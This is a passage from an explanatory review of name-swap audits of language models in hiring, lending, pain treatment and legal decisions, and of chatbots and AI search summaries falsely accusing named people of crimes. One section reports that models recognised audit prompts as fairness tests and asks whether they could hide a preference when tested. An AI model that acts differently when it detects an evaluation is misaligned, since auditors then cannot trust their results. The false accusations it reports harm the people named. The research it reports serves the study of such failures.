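| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |

Nine of the newer models significantly favored Black names, four had no significant gap, and none significantly favored white names. Seven of the nine gaps remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

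The gender results, based on 48,048 pairs per model, are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men, ten of the other twelve models favored women, and two had no significant gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in the study, 5.80 points in favor of women, but no significant race gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that models learned a preference for white names from their training text, that developers' later training overcorrected it, and that better methods are now bringing models closer to neutral. The gaps for OpenAI's models fit this explanation, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, had the second-largest gap in favor of Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only one of the 14 models that dates from 2023, so its preference for white men could be peculiar to that model rather than common among models of that time.

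The paper also reports that models favoring Black names tend to favor women, which would make sense if the same training caused both. The figures in the table don't support this pattern well. The correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both figures, and it falls to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

Some details limit how far these results apply to hiring tools. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were mostly cheaper versions rather than the companies' strongest, though an employer with thousands of résumés might well choose a cheap model. The researchers also turned off hidden reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, apparently with the same prompt. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so that model's figures deserve less trust.

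A second 2026 audit, *Minimal But Conditional*, supports the broad conclusion. It first confirmed that the three current models it covered could tell better candidates from worse ones. This check is useful because a model that ignores qualifications could treat all names equally and still be useless. The study then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt and adding language about "culture fit". Race and gender bias stayed very small. The models seemed to prefer candidates who looked more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the study built the résumés.

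### Why earlier audits disagreed

Audits from 2024 had much less consistent results. The one with the starkest numbers, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested a different kind of model. It studied three embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so software can find the résumés whose numbers are closest to those of a job description without asking the model to judge the candidates.

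Wilson and Caliskan put names on more than 500 real résumés, selected the 10% closest to each job description and checked which names were overrepresented. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and white men's names were favored over Black men's names in all of them. These figures are the share of tests that found a preference, not the size of the preference, so they don't mean that a white applicant had an 85% chance of beating a Black applicant.

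The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large public collection of web text, roughly matching the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were about as frequent as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The first comparison is closer to what real applicants would experience, but the second isolates race better. The difference suggests that how often a name appears in a model's training data can matter as much as the group it signals.

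An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling an applicant the outcome of an application, without providing a résumé or specifying whether the applicant was accepted or rejected. They varied the first name, the job and a short statement of how qualified the applicant was, and collected over two million emails. The difference in acceptance rates between the most and least accepted groups ranged from 1.60 to 3.78 points, depending on the model. Hispanic men were the least accepted group for only three of the five models in the paper's main comparison, although the paper describes them as uniformly the least accepted.

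Names mattered most when the applicant's qualifications were ambiguous. One model, Mistral-7B, accepted 52.8% of "somewhat qualified" applicants with white men's names and 42.9% of those with white women's names. It accepted 98.5% of "highly qualified" applicants in both groups and almost no unqualified applicants. An audit that uses mainly strong or mainly weak candidates could easily miss the ten-point difference among somewhat qualified ones.

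Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used the most realistic applications in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). They obtained 801 people's applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each application, changing the name, pronouns and title so that each signaled a different combination of race and gender. Eight models then rated the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to white ones.

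Gaebler and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to stored knowledge about the district, which is racially diverse, by replacing it with a mostly white district in West Virginia. The results from GPT-3.5 were similar. Rewording the prompt, leaving out the interviews and telling the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines also made little difference.

Model generation is an obvious explanation for the disagreement between the audits, but GPT-3.5 shows that it can't be the whole explanation. Three of the studies used versions of this model:

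| Study | Task for GPT-3.5 | Groups it favored |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a short profile | White applicants over Black ones, and men over women |
| An and colleagues | Write an acceptance or rejection email | Hispanic women most, Hispanic men least, white men below average |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a full application from 1 to 5 | Women and minority candidates |

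Gaebler and colleagues used a version of the model from early 2024, and Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023, so the versions may have differed. But the tasks differed far more. A model given only a first name has little to use besides what it infers about the person's group, while a long interview transcript provides a lot of other evidence. Embedding models may also lack much of the training that developers use to make chat assistants behave acceptably. Both teams suspect that this training affects the direction of bias, but neither compared the same model before and after it.

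The cutoff a study uses to turn ratings into decisions can also change its result. When Gaebler and colleagues compared real applicants under their own names, Black and Hispanic applicants advanced more often than white applicants with a cutoff of 5, less often with a cutoff of 4, and at almost the same rate with a cutoff of 3. These are different people with different qualifications, so the differences aren't name effects, and some could be due to chance. But a name effect could depend on the cutoff in the same way.

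These studies suggest that recent chat models, when asked for a decision on a complete profile, usually show small gaps between groups, more often in favor of Black and female names than against them. An employer who uses an embedding model or a different prompt can't assume the same result, so it would be a mistake to average the studies into a single estimate of how biased language models are.

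### Names and the wording of summaries

Recruiters may read a model's summary of a résumé without opening the résumé itself. To test whether names affect these summaries, Nghiem and colleagues had four models write 982,656 summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés, each presented under names signaling eight combinations of race and gender. The first three sentences of a summary had to report the applicant's experience, and the fourth had to explain how it suited the job.

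The factual sentences stayed largely the same whatever the name, and average tone differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fourth sentence varied more, though mainly in a minority of cases and in the three open models. For one application for a chief executive job, Llama-3.1-8B wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but listed "staff management" among the applicant's experience under a Black man's name. Only the second wording presents managing staff as something the applicant has done. Almost none of the summaries included the applicant's name, so a recruiter would have no reason to suspect that it had influenced the wording.

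Nghiem and colleagues then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The raters read the résumé, the full summary or only the fourth sentence. To measure how often a name changed a decision, the researchers assumed that applicants needed a 6 to advance. If k of the eight versions of a résumé reach that score, the share of name pairs with different decisions is:

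flip rate = k × (8 − k) ÷ 28

For example, if seven versions pass and one fails, 7 × 1 ÷ 28 = 25% of the possible pairs of names get different decisions. These are the averages for summaries written by Gemma:

| Rater and text | Résumés with scores at least 2 points apart | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% |
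| Gemma, résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma, full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma, fourth sentence only | 20.6% | 10.2% |

Some racial groups consistently scored higher than others when the raters read the résumés themselves. When the raters read only the fourth sentence, these differences became negligible, but scores for the same résumé under different names varied more. The second arrangement would therefore have looked better in an audit of group averages, even though it treated individual applicants less consistently. Nghiem and colleagues call this "symmetric instability" because the score changes help and hurt every group about equally.

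Much of this instability comes from applications for which the models' wording varies even when the name stays the same. The researchers defined a large change in wording as one bigger than 95% of the changes between repeated runs with the same name. Of the cases with a large change after a name swap, 72 to 88% also had one when the name stayed the same. The models' inferences about race probably played some part, because in seven of eight tests, swapping names within a racial group was less likely to produce a large change than swapping names across groups.

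Nghiem and colleagues recommend that employers run each application twice under the applicant's own name and have a person review it if the two results differ substantially. But this would miss an applicant whom the model consistently mistakes for someone else, because both runs would contain the same error.

### Differences inside the model

An audit of decisions can also miss differences in how a model processes names. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a signal of expertise in the internal activity of three small models. They averaged each model's activity over sentences by self-described experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. They could then measure how strongly the model's activity pointed in the resulting direction when the model processed a résumé.

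The signal affected the model's hiring decisions. Given 111 résumés for an IT job, Gemma-2-2B normally recommended hiring 49.6% of the candidates. The rate rose to 74.6% when the researchers strengthened the signal and fell to 24.8% when they reversed it. Fuentes and Mueller report that the signal differed between demographic groups even though hiring rates did not differ significantly. They warn that a different prompt or further training could make such hidden differences appear in hiring decisions.

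That is plausible, but they didn't demonstrate it in hiring. It is also unclear whether the signal always represents expertise, because in Llama-3-8B rejected candidates often had more of it than accepted ones. With only 111 résumés, they could also have missed a small gap in hiring rates.

Differences begin even earlier, when software splits names into tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei found that, among fairly common first names, 64.8% of those typical of white men were a single token in at least one of the 12 systems they checked, compared with 12.1% of those typical of Black women. Rarity and length explained only part of this gap. After adjusting for both, the odds of being a single token were 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's, and less than half as high for Black and Hispanic names as for white ones. An audit that compares white men's names with Black women's names therefore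 often also compares whole names with split ones.

The internal differences that Nayeem and Rafiei found between single-token and split names came from the probabilities that three models gave to various adjectives partway through their calculations. Each adjective had a weight, with higher values for more favorable words. In a test about a fellowship, for example, "excellent" counted as +5.00, "promising" as +0.94 and "lacking" as −3.13. The score for a name was:

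score = sum of (probability of adjective × weight of adjective)

In the hiring test, single-token names scored 0.072 higher than matched names split into several tokens, which corresponds to a gain of about 2.3 percentage points in the probability of favorable adjectives. Single-token names scored higher in all eight combinations of race and gender, so race alone does not explain the gap.

But the hiring gap reversed by the end of the calculation, where the model produces its answer, so an internal advantage for a name does not reliably predict the final decision. These measurements are more useful as a warning to auditors to match names on how they split into tokens and how common they are, as well as on race and gender.

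### Group averages and individual names

A callback gap of zero means that about as many pairs favor one group as the other, so names can still change many decisions. Claude 3 Haiku had no significant race gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but it gave different answers in 2,282 pairs. Given its 25% callback rate, it advanced only one of two applicants with identical qualifications in nearly a third of the pairs where it advanced anyone. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was also close to zero, yet it gave different answers more often than GPT-3.5-turbo, which had a clear gap.

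Some of these differences could be noise, even though Gao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time. They report no repeated runs with the same name, so readers can't separate noise from the effects of particular names.

Averaging over names makes sense only if names from the same group have similar effects. For human employers, researchers have checked this. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, the research paper behind the institute's summary, compared contact rates for the 76 first names in their experiment. Even if employers treated all names equally, the observed rates would differ by luck, so the researchers subtracted the variation that luck would produce:

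real variation between names = observed variance − average squared standard error

The result corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage point. Race and sex alone accounted for about 1.1 points, which exceeds the total only because both numbers are estimates. Individual names explained essentially nothing beyond that, and in a separate test the researchers found no significant differences between first names of the same race and sex.

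This is roughly what one would expect from human recruiters, who have probably never heard of the applicant and can infer little from the name beyond race and gender. A model, however, may have read about someone with that name. Gao and colleagues could run the same calculation on their models, but their paper reports only group results.

Even that calculation would provide little evidence of how a model treats a recognizable person, because the names come from lists of common ones. If a list did include a name with a bad reputation, it would barely change the average. Suppose an audit of 24,024 pairs uses 1,000 full names for each race, so that each name appears about 24 times. Suppose also that a model that normally advances half of all applicants rejects one of these names every time. The name's group would lose 12 callbacks, which would change the gap by 12 ÷ 24,024, or 0.05 percentage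 points. The margin of error for most models in the study was several times larger.

Existing audits may include famous people's names by accident. Wilson and Caliskan used the surname Williams for every applicant because it is common among both Black and white Americans. One of their white men's first names was John, so some résumés had the same name as John Williams, the composer of the *Star Wars* music. His fame may have helped those résumés, hurt them or made no difference. In the group results, this name counts as one of 40 white names.

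The auditors' checks also concerned groups. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models for each applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched what the researchers intended in more than 90% of cases. This confirmed that the names conveyed the right race and gender, but testing for individual recall or namesake error would also have required asking the models who each applicant was.

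## Name-swap audits of lending and medical decisions

The results of lending audits depend heavily on how the file signals race. Some models have given much worse terms to applicants whose files said they were Black, but when researchers changed only the name, they found small effects or none. A mortgage file consists mostly of numbers, such as income, debt and credit score, so a name might have less influence in lending than in hiring. Like the hiring audits, these tests provide little evidence about whether models recall particular people.

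### Mortgage applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US loan applications from 2022. They gave each one three invented credit scores (640, 715 and 790), because the public data omit the real ones, and added a line saying the applicant was Black or white. In April 2024 they asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and which of 15 interest rates to offer.

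GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than for white applicants with identical files, and it recommended interest rates 35 basis points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points had about the same effect on approval. Both gaps were wider for applicants with weaker credit. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 47 basis points. That rate difference would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years on an average loan.

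US lenders cannot legally use race in these decisions, so a real prompt is unlikely to mention it. Bowen and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments without the line about race. In one, they added names that more than 80% of survey respondents had perceived as Black or as white. In the other, they added the city in the applicant's state with either the highest or the lowest share of Black residents.

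| Signal of race | Approval gap | Interest-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the file | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| Name | 1.3 points | 10 basis points |
| City | 0.3 points (not significant) | 6 basis points |

The name gaps were also larger for weaker applicants. Regression figures in a slide presentation of the study by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) imply gaps of about 2.5 points and 15 basis points at a credit score of 654. Some of this effect may reflect the wealth or class that a name suggests rather than race.

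Bowen and colleagues repeated the stated-race experiment on seven other models, including Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. The approval results varied more, partly because the smaller Llama model approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the prompts that described a Black applicant, and in the answers it gave, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often than white ones. The researchers tested names only on GPT-4 Turbo, so the name gap could be specific to that model.

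Repayment records don't justify the higher rates for Black borrowers. Among 1,000 approved loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. When GPT-4 Turbo saw neither race nor name, its rates for the two groups were almost the same after adjustment for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio, so it does not seem to have inferred race from the financial figures. When the prompt stated the borrower's actual race, the model's rates were about 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers.

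Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. The researchers tested this instruction only in prompts that stated race, and it might have less effect on an association that never appears in the model's output.

Other models vary in whether they favor white applicants when a file states race. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), two Llama 3.1 models and Mistral v0.3 charged Black applicants more under a simple prompt, while Command R charged them less.

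A more recent audit that changed only the names found no racial gap in approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of invented US mortgage applications. The model approved 27.27% under white names and 27.13% under Black names. Only 22 pairs got different answers, 12 favoring the white name and 10 the Black name. The model's confidence in its answers also did not differ by race. Two other open models, from Meta and Alibaba, showed no gap either.

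The counts imply a 95% range for the approval gap of roughly −0.5 to +0.75 percentage points, which excludes the 1.3 points that Bowen and colleagues found for names. But the two studies used very different applications. Tripathy and Buckmann randomly drew incomes from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million, so probably many applicants would have been rejected whatever their name. Bowen and colleagues used real applications, and GPT-4 Turbo approved about nine in ten of them.

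Gemma's internal activity differed between Black and white names, and the difference grew from layer to layer until it nearly disappeared in the last one. When the researchers added a greatly amplified copy of this difference to the middle layers, almost all of 32 approvals under white names turned into denials. The reverse change had little effect on denials under Black names. This shows that the model retains information that could change a decision, but the amplification was artificial, and the ordinary outputs showed no sign that the information affected decisions.

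### Anthropic's test of 70 decisions

An older test found a preference in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 scenarios, each ending in a yes-or-no question, on subjects including mortgages, insurance claims, parole, work visas and organ transplants. They varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 questions. For each group, they measured how much the log odds of a "yes" differed from those for a 60-year-old white man.

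When the researchers stated race and gender, Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less likely to answer yes for people over 60. When they signaled race and gender through names instead, the advantages were much smaller but still statistically significant for every group except Black people.

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.0 thus had opposite biases, but both responded more strongly to a stated race than to a name. The developer may not explain the difference, since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave Black mortgage applicants worse terms only months later. The tasks also differed, with one using scenarios written to leave room for judgment and the other using lists of loan figures. All these models are now old, and the results are mainly useful as history.

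### Does the format reverse the bias?

The format of the question could explain some of these disagreements. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, had 14 models assess appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education costs, modeled on GoFundMe campaigns. The models slightly favored minority names when they rated appeals one at a time, but put some minority groups lower when they ranked appeals side by side. If the same happened with loans or patients, a bank or hospital that tested its system with ratings could miss that its rankings put some minority groups lower.

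Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They presented 12 résumés, 12 consumer credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients under 40 names each, five for every combination of four races and two genders. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each file's priority from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision (interview, approve or send to urgent care), and ranked files in groups of four. Including several side experiments, the study used 40,726 requests.

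The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's. No difference was statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests, which limits the expected share of false findings.

Some of the ratings did favor Black names, though, as Lukk's did. Credit files scored 0.045 points higher under Black names than under white ones, with a 95% range of 0.016 to 0.074. That result has a p-value of about 0.003, but as one of 36 findings it would need a p-value below about 0.0014 to be statistically significant. Résumés scored 0.047 points higher under Black names, roughly half of Lukk's 0.090, and patient files showed almost no difference. When the researchers let two of the models reason before rating résumés, the average advantage for Black names in those models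 fell from 0.075 to 0.009. The models may have a very small preference for Black names in ratings, but the yes-or-no decisions suggest that it rarely matters. In hiring, approval rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

### Which effects the study could have missed

A finding of no difference means little if the test could not have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and seeing whether their analysis recovered them:

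| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities. Its estimates for the smaller ones were about right, but their ranges included zero, so in a real audit the researchers would have reported no significant effect. The ranking penalty they were looking for was also this small. Lukk's largest penalty was 0.067 positions, for Asian names, equivalent to dropping one place in one of every 15 rankings.

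They therefore also used an equivalence test. An ordinary test starts from the assumption of no difference and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as some chosen margin, here the 0.067 positions, and looks for evidence that it is smaller. The test succeeds if the whole 90% range around the estimate lies within the margin on both sides of zero:

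90% range = estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

If 1.645 times the standard error is more than 0.067, the test cannot succeed, even with an estimate of exactly zero. This calculation uses the standard errors from the study:

| Rankings | Standard error | 1.645 × standard error | Can the test succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, original data | 0.090 | 0.148 | No |
| Hiring, with extra data | 0.027 | 0.044 | Yes |
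| Lending | 0.047 | 0.077 | No |
| Triage | 0.083 | 0.137 | No |

Vohra and Ravikiran collected 3,000 more rankings for hiring. The combined estimate for Black names was +0.008 positions, with a 90% range of about −0.036 to +0.052, which is within the margin. They collected no extra rankings for lending or triage, so they can rule out a penalty as large as the margin only in hiring. In triage, the smallest effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.232 positions, so it could easily have missed a model that moved Black patients down one place in one of every ten rankings.

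Even the hiring result has limits. The researchers disclose that they ordered the extra data after seeing the first estimate. They also took the margin from Lukk's result for Asian names but applied it to Black names, for which Lukk had found no ranking penalty. The ratings were more precise, and in all three fields they rule out an effect as large as Lukk's 0.090 points.

Individual names mattered very little, at least among these ordinary ones. Leaving out any one of the 40 names changed the main estimates by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

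### What the audit itself contributes

Some of the ranking groups contained the same file four times, under a Black, a white, a Hispanic and an Asian name. Afterwards, the researchers showed each model the prompt it had been given and asked what the prompt was for, offering five possible answers that included a fairness test. The models chose the fairness test every time. When asked without a list of answers, they still described 89% of these prompts as tests of fairness or bias.

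The models also gave all four applicants the same rank every time. An auditor might take this as proof of equal treatment, or might suspect that the models had recognized the test and were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran tested a simpler explanation, that the models tie any applicants whose files are nearly identical. They made more groups in which all the names signaled the same race and gender, and the files differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The models tied all of those applicants too, and were just as likely to call the comparisons fairness tests.

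The prompt allowed equal ranks, and a tie is the obvious answer when four files contain the same qualifications, so the ties provide very little evidence about race. A model that ranks a Black applicant lower only when two files are close but not identical, as real files usually are, could tie every identical group and still discriminate in use. The models recognized the test whenever the files were identical, so the effect of recognition, if any, can't be separated from the effect of identical files.

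For this reason, all the ranking estimates come from disguised groups, which mixed four files of different quality. The researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often with each level of quality and in each position. The models never ranked these files as tied, and only 2% of their open-ended answers mentioned fairness or bias. When the models were given the list of possible answers, the figure rose to 70%, but it was 74% for similar groups with no racial contrast. The list seems to have prompted the answer, so auditors should be cautious about claims that a model "knew" it was being tested.

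Lukk's results suggest that racial disparities can be larger when the name swap is less obvious. When models divided $10,000 among appeals that were identical except for the names, they usually split it equally, and the average racial disparity was $36. When the appeals also differed in other ways, the average disparity was $121.

The order of the files had at least as much influence as the names. In the disguised groups, the first file ranked 0.11 positions higher than it otherwise would have (95% range 0.03 to 0.18). This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the difference was within the margin of error. An employer or hospital that always lists files alphabetically could give people whose names come first a small, lasting advantage, regardless of what a model associates with those names.

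Vohra and Ravikiran also discovered that an apparent racial penalty in their hiring test came from how they had assigned names to résumés. When they reworded the hiring instructions, résumés with Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points. But their schedule had happened to pair Black names with weaker résumés, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared the same résumés, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points.

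### Pain and opioids

Doctors in the United States treat pain less fully in minority patients than in white ones, and a model trained on medical text might learn to do the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested for this in 17 models, some under more than one setting, such as reasoning on or off, for a total of 24 configurations. Most configurations answered 50 clinician-written cases from the public dataset Q-Pain, and all answered six shorter cases. For each case, the configuration rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. The researchers either stated the patient's race and sex or used a name, then compared the answers for each patient with those for a white man with the same symptoms.

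None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. The largest difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points, and equivalence tests showed that 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point. The results for opioid decisions were less certain. The equivalence margin would have to be about 16 percentage points to cover every difference in how often the models offered an opioid, which is too wide to rule out differences that would concern a hospital.

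These results agree fairly well with those of Vohra and Ravikiran. Both studies found no reliable penalty for minority names, and both measured ratings more precisely than the choices that would matter most to a patient. When Young and Matthews corrected for multiple tests only within each configuration, six differences remained significant, all favoring Black patients and all from cases that stated the patient's race.

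The study also includes a rare case in which one ordinary name may have affected the ratings. In a smaller experiment with two names per group, Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain higher than white men's. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white men, Greg Baker. His average rating was 7.67, while the other 15 names ranged from 7.73 to 7.83. Patients from other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh, the other white man. An audit with Greg Baker as its only white man might have reported a bias in favor of women and minorities.

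The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they didn't test the difference between the names and had only 30 responses for each. They also didn't ask Gemma whether it associated the name with anyone. But the example shows why an audit needs several names per group.

Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when the same prompt was repeated. Ministral 3 reversed its decision on strong opioids in 16.0% of repeated runs with the same name and in 18.9% of comparable runs with a different name, so most of the reversals after a name change may be ordinary variation between runs.

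Including the patient's own pain rating in the case can also make an audit's result misleading. In a pilot, two of the four models copied that rating every time. Changing the name could not have affected their ratings, so equal ratings across names would not have been evidence of equal treatment.

The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. For the same white male patients, the share of answers recommending a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model. A hospital that checks only for racial gaps could approve a system that gives equally poor recommendations for patients of every race.

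### Legal, asylum and benefits files

No published audit seems to have taken complete court, asylum or benefits files and changed only the name. The closest legal evidence comes from Basu and Chakraborty, whose short cases included sentencing recommendations and judgments about whether a lawsuit had merit. Across ten fields, swapping names or other signs of race and gender changed 2.2% of decisions on average and no more than 4.7% in any field, both below the study's 5% noise level.

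That is weak reassurance about any particular model, because each was tested on only ten of these pairs per field. If a name changed a model's decision in one case out of 20, ten pairs would show no change about 60% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty also tested GPT-5.2 on 300 cases built from the charges, prior records and ages of real defendants. Its decisions changed more often on these cases than the 11 models' decisions did, on average, on the invented ones. Realistic files might therefore reveal effects that short invented ones miss.

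The closest evidence on benefits decisions is Lukk's study of charitable appeals. The reason someone needed help influenced the models roughly ten times as much as race or gender did. Models gave less to people who seemed to be at fault for their problems, such as a worker fired for missing shifts because of drinking. Welfare offices usually apply fixed eligibility rules, which leave less room for such judgments.

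In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose which of two invented applicants to admit to the United States, using 10,000 pairs. Plans for work mattered most to both models, as they had to people in an earlier experiment. The researchers also found stereotypes about nationality, but the profiles stated each applicant's country and gave no names, so the results don't show what a model would infer from a name.

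An asylum audit would need a different design from a hiring audit. An asylum file states the applicant's country and often their ethnicity or religion, which may be the reason for the persecution they describe. Putting an English name on an Eritrean's file would make the story less believable, and a model could reasonably respond to the mismatch. A fairer test would swap names equally common in the same community, then add the name of a person in the news.

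## Cases of mistaken identity and the law

AI systems in public use have attributed crimes to people who did not commit them, and at least one man lost a booking as a result. But no public report seems to link a rejected job, loan or benefits application to something a model had stored about the applicant. The known errors appeared in chatbots and search summaries, and people found them by looking up their own names or hearing about the output from someone else. Rejected applicants rarely see what a model wrote, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such errors don't happen in screening.

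### False accusations

Martin Bernklau, a German reporter, spent years covering criminal trials. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot, and its answers described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a con man who preyed on widowed people. In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), computing lecturer Simon Thorne attributes the error to stored knowledge. He presumes that the training text included Bernklau's articles, where his byline appeared near words about abuse and fraud.

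That is plausible, but Futurism reports that Bernklau used the version of Copilot built into the search engine Bing, so Copilot may have found his articles through live search and misread them, with or without help from stored associations. Futurism also reports that Copilot gave out his address, his phone number and a route to his home. Prosecutors rejected his criminal complaint because no real person had made the claims. Microsoft promised a Bavarian data protection official that it would delete the claims, but Bernklau said they reappeared after three days. After that, Copilot seemed to block his name altogether.

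A similar mix-up may have happened to James Keene, an American author. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, then earned a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. According to the court ruling quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Keene alleges that in 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claim. The system therefore used live search, but the false statement arose when the model wrote its summary.

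Both men's names appear in the same texts as criminals' names, as do the names of many lawyers, witnesses and victims, but neither man shares a name with a criminal.

Other cases are ordinary namesake errors. In *When AI gets it wrong*, Brent Homan describes a complaint he received as Guernsey's data protection commissioner. A search engine's AI summary had linked the complainant to a serious crime by combining fragments about different people, largely because they shared a surname. Homan's office helped the person contact the regulator responsible for the company, which eventually corrected the summary. He does not mention any employer or lender acting on the false information.

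A First Nation north of Halifax canceled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after confronting him with a Google AI Overview that falsely listed convictions for sexual offenses. The First Nation later apologized. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, carried a report in May 2026 that MacIsaac was suing Google for $1.5 million. He traces the error to web articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. If he is right, the error came from live search. No court has tested his claims.

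Companies can have the same problem. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews linked two Munich publishers to subscription traps and other scams. According to a Techdirt summary of the resulting court ruling, the system had confused them with other companies that were in fact dubious, and drew connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. According to the ruling, nobody disputed that Google's autocomplete suggested the suspicious search when someone typed the company's name.

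The clearest case without live search comes from Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his hometown and the number of his sons. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian regulator (noyb, 2025). The group notes that OpenAI has since released a model with web search, which implies that the earlier model answered without it.

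The correct details might be stored knowledge, or they might be lucky guesses, since the name is recognizably Norwegian and Trondheim is one of the country's largest cities. The model seems to have entirely invented the murders, as models have also invented details in tests on obscure names. No ruling on the complaint appears to be public.

It is harder to say where the statements about Robert Starbuck, an American activist, came from. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025 that Starbuck alleges are false, including accusations of rape and an assault conviction. Starbuck says the models also made up their sources, which suggests that they invented the claims rather than misread a web page. His complaint also relies on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google argues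 that this statement is unreliable, and is probably right, because chatbots normally can't access logs of other people's conversations. An applicant who asks a model why it rejected them couldn't rely on its answer either.

### Liability for false statements

So far, American courts have mostly decided whether these cases may continue. In 2025, OpenAI defeated a claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the false statement had seen several warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the court held that a reader in his position could not have taken the statement as fact.

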